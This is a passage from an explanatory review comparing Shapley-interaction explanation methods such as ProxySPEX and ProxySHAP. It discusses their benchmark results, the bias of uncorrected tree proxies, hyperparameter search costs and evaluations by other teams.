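The benchmark used a slightly modified version of ProxySPEX. The published method normally tunes its trees, but here it used XGBoost's default settings so that it and ProxySHAP started from the same trees. It also kept only enough Fourier coefficients to cover 95% of their total squared size. Dropping the small ones can distort SII, as it can with SPEX. When Thies and colleagues raised the cut-off, ProxySPEX's values moved closer to ProxySHAP's. The comparison therefore mainly shows that calculating the index directly from the trees is better than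 calculating it from a shortened list of Fourier coefficients.

The direct calculation was also between 2 and more than 10,000 times as fast as the Fourier conversion, except for some triples in trees with three levels. The total time differs much less when the model is slow, because at 100 milliseconds per call, the calls take up most of the time under either method.

On three data sets with more than 1,000 features, ProxySHAP again had lower errors than ProxySPEX for pairwise interactions and took less time. All three explained models were LightGBM ensembles trained on tables, so these results don't show how the methods compare on long texts.

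### Do trees have an unfair advantage?

Thies and colleagues report that ProxySHAP kept its lead on TabPFN, image and language transformers, graph networks, CLIP and the synthetic models. They cite this result to answer an objection they raise themselves, that tree proxies might look good in this benchmark because so many of the explained models are trees.

The reply is convincing for short inputs, where 28 data sets involve no tree models and have exact values computed from all coalitions. It is weaker for inputs with more than 35 features, because every data set with exact values at that size comes from explaining a tree ensemble, and the only other models with known interactions are the two synthetic ones.

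The CLIP experiment described earlier tested longer inputs, using 200 captioned images with 60 to 72 features each, but had no exact values for comparison. Thies and colleagues instead added the features in order of estimated importance, removed them in the same order, and measured the area between the two resulting curves of CLIP's output. By this measure, uncorrected ProxySHAP did better than both ProxySPEX and the regression. The correction did not improve the result and made the calculation take about ten times as long.

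They also report an R² for 30 of these explanations. It is not comparable with the scores for SPEX because it divides the squared error by the sum of the squared outputs instead of by their variance. If the outputs averaged 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, an explanation that always predicted 1 would score 0.96 on this measure and 0 on the usual one. The score can still rank methods on the same input.

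A tree proxy can also be inaccurate when the model being explained is itself a tree model. In their study of OddSHAP, Fumagalli and colleagues compared estimates of single-feature Shapley values using about 100 model calls per feature. On the breast-cancer data, where the explained model is a tree ensemble, an uncorrected proxy had 13 times the error of a regression without interactions.

### What an uncorrected proxy explains

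Interactions computed exactly from a proxy may still differ from those of the original model. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that when the trees predict the model poorly, the interactions may not represent the model's reasoning. Fumagalli and colleagues add that the error may remain even with unlimited calls to the model, unless the proxy can reproduce the model exactly.

For single features, correcting the proxy reduced the error on all eight of their tasks, by factors between 1.4 and 12. On seven of the eight, the uncorrected proxy was less accurate than a regression without interactions. This need not contradict the poster's comparison with KernelSHAP, which allowed at most nine calls per feature. Trees seem to help most when few calls are allowed, while regression seems to catch up as the number of calls grows.

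ProxySHAP addresses the objection with its correction, but recommends against applying it to most long inputs. For an interaction among three words in a 200-word text, ProxySHAP is in practice an uncorrected proxy too. A user can test the trees on new masks, but as with SPEX, good predictions on half-masked inputs don't guarantee accurate Shapley interactions.

Better-fitting trees reduce the bias without adding sampling noise. Thies and colleagues searched for good settings by trying 200 combinations and fitting each one five times, for a total of 1,000 fits per explanation. The search requires no extra model calls, but they acknowledge that it takes a lot of computation. ProxySPEX tries only 18 combinations, or 90 fits.

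To reduce computation, they skipped the search and always used the settings it had selected most often, which were 2,000 trees with three levels instead of 100 trees with six. This worked about as well as the full search at small and medium budgets. On two of the data sets with more than 1,000 features, it outperformed the default settings at every budget. However, a tree with three levels cannot represent an interaction among four or more features.

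### Outside tests and later uses

The ProxySHAP benchmark is the most extensive test of ProxySPEX by a separate team, although that team was presenting a competing method. The OddSHAP study shares authors with both the ProxySHAP and ProxySPEX papers. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, call for tests on at least dozens of diverse tasks, including some with a known ground truth. ProxySHAP comes much closer to that standard than ProxySPEX, which was tested on four data sets. Sanchez and Yu also ask whether an explanation stays the same after small changes in the data. The ProxySPEX paper does not report whether a second random sample of masks would give the same interactions. Sanchez and Yu include SPEX among the methods that struggle to meet parts of their standard, although Yu co-authored both SPEX and ProxySPEX.

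Some later work uses these methods only to choose interactions and then estimates their sizes in another way. OddSHAP uses ProxySPEX to find interactions. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses SPEX to choose which interactions to add to an additive model, and tests whether that model predicts well. It compares six ways of scoring the interactions, including SII, Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor, and none is best for every number of added interactions. Choosing interactions is easier than measuring them, since a biased estimate can still rank the right ones highest.
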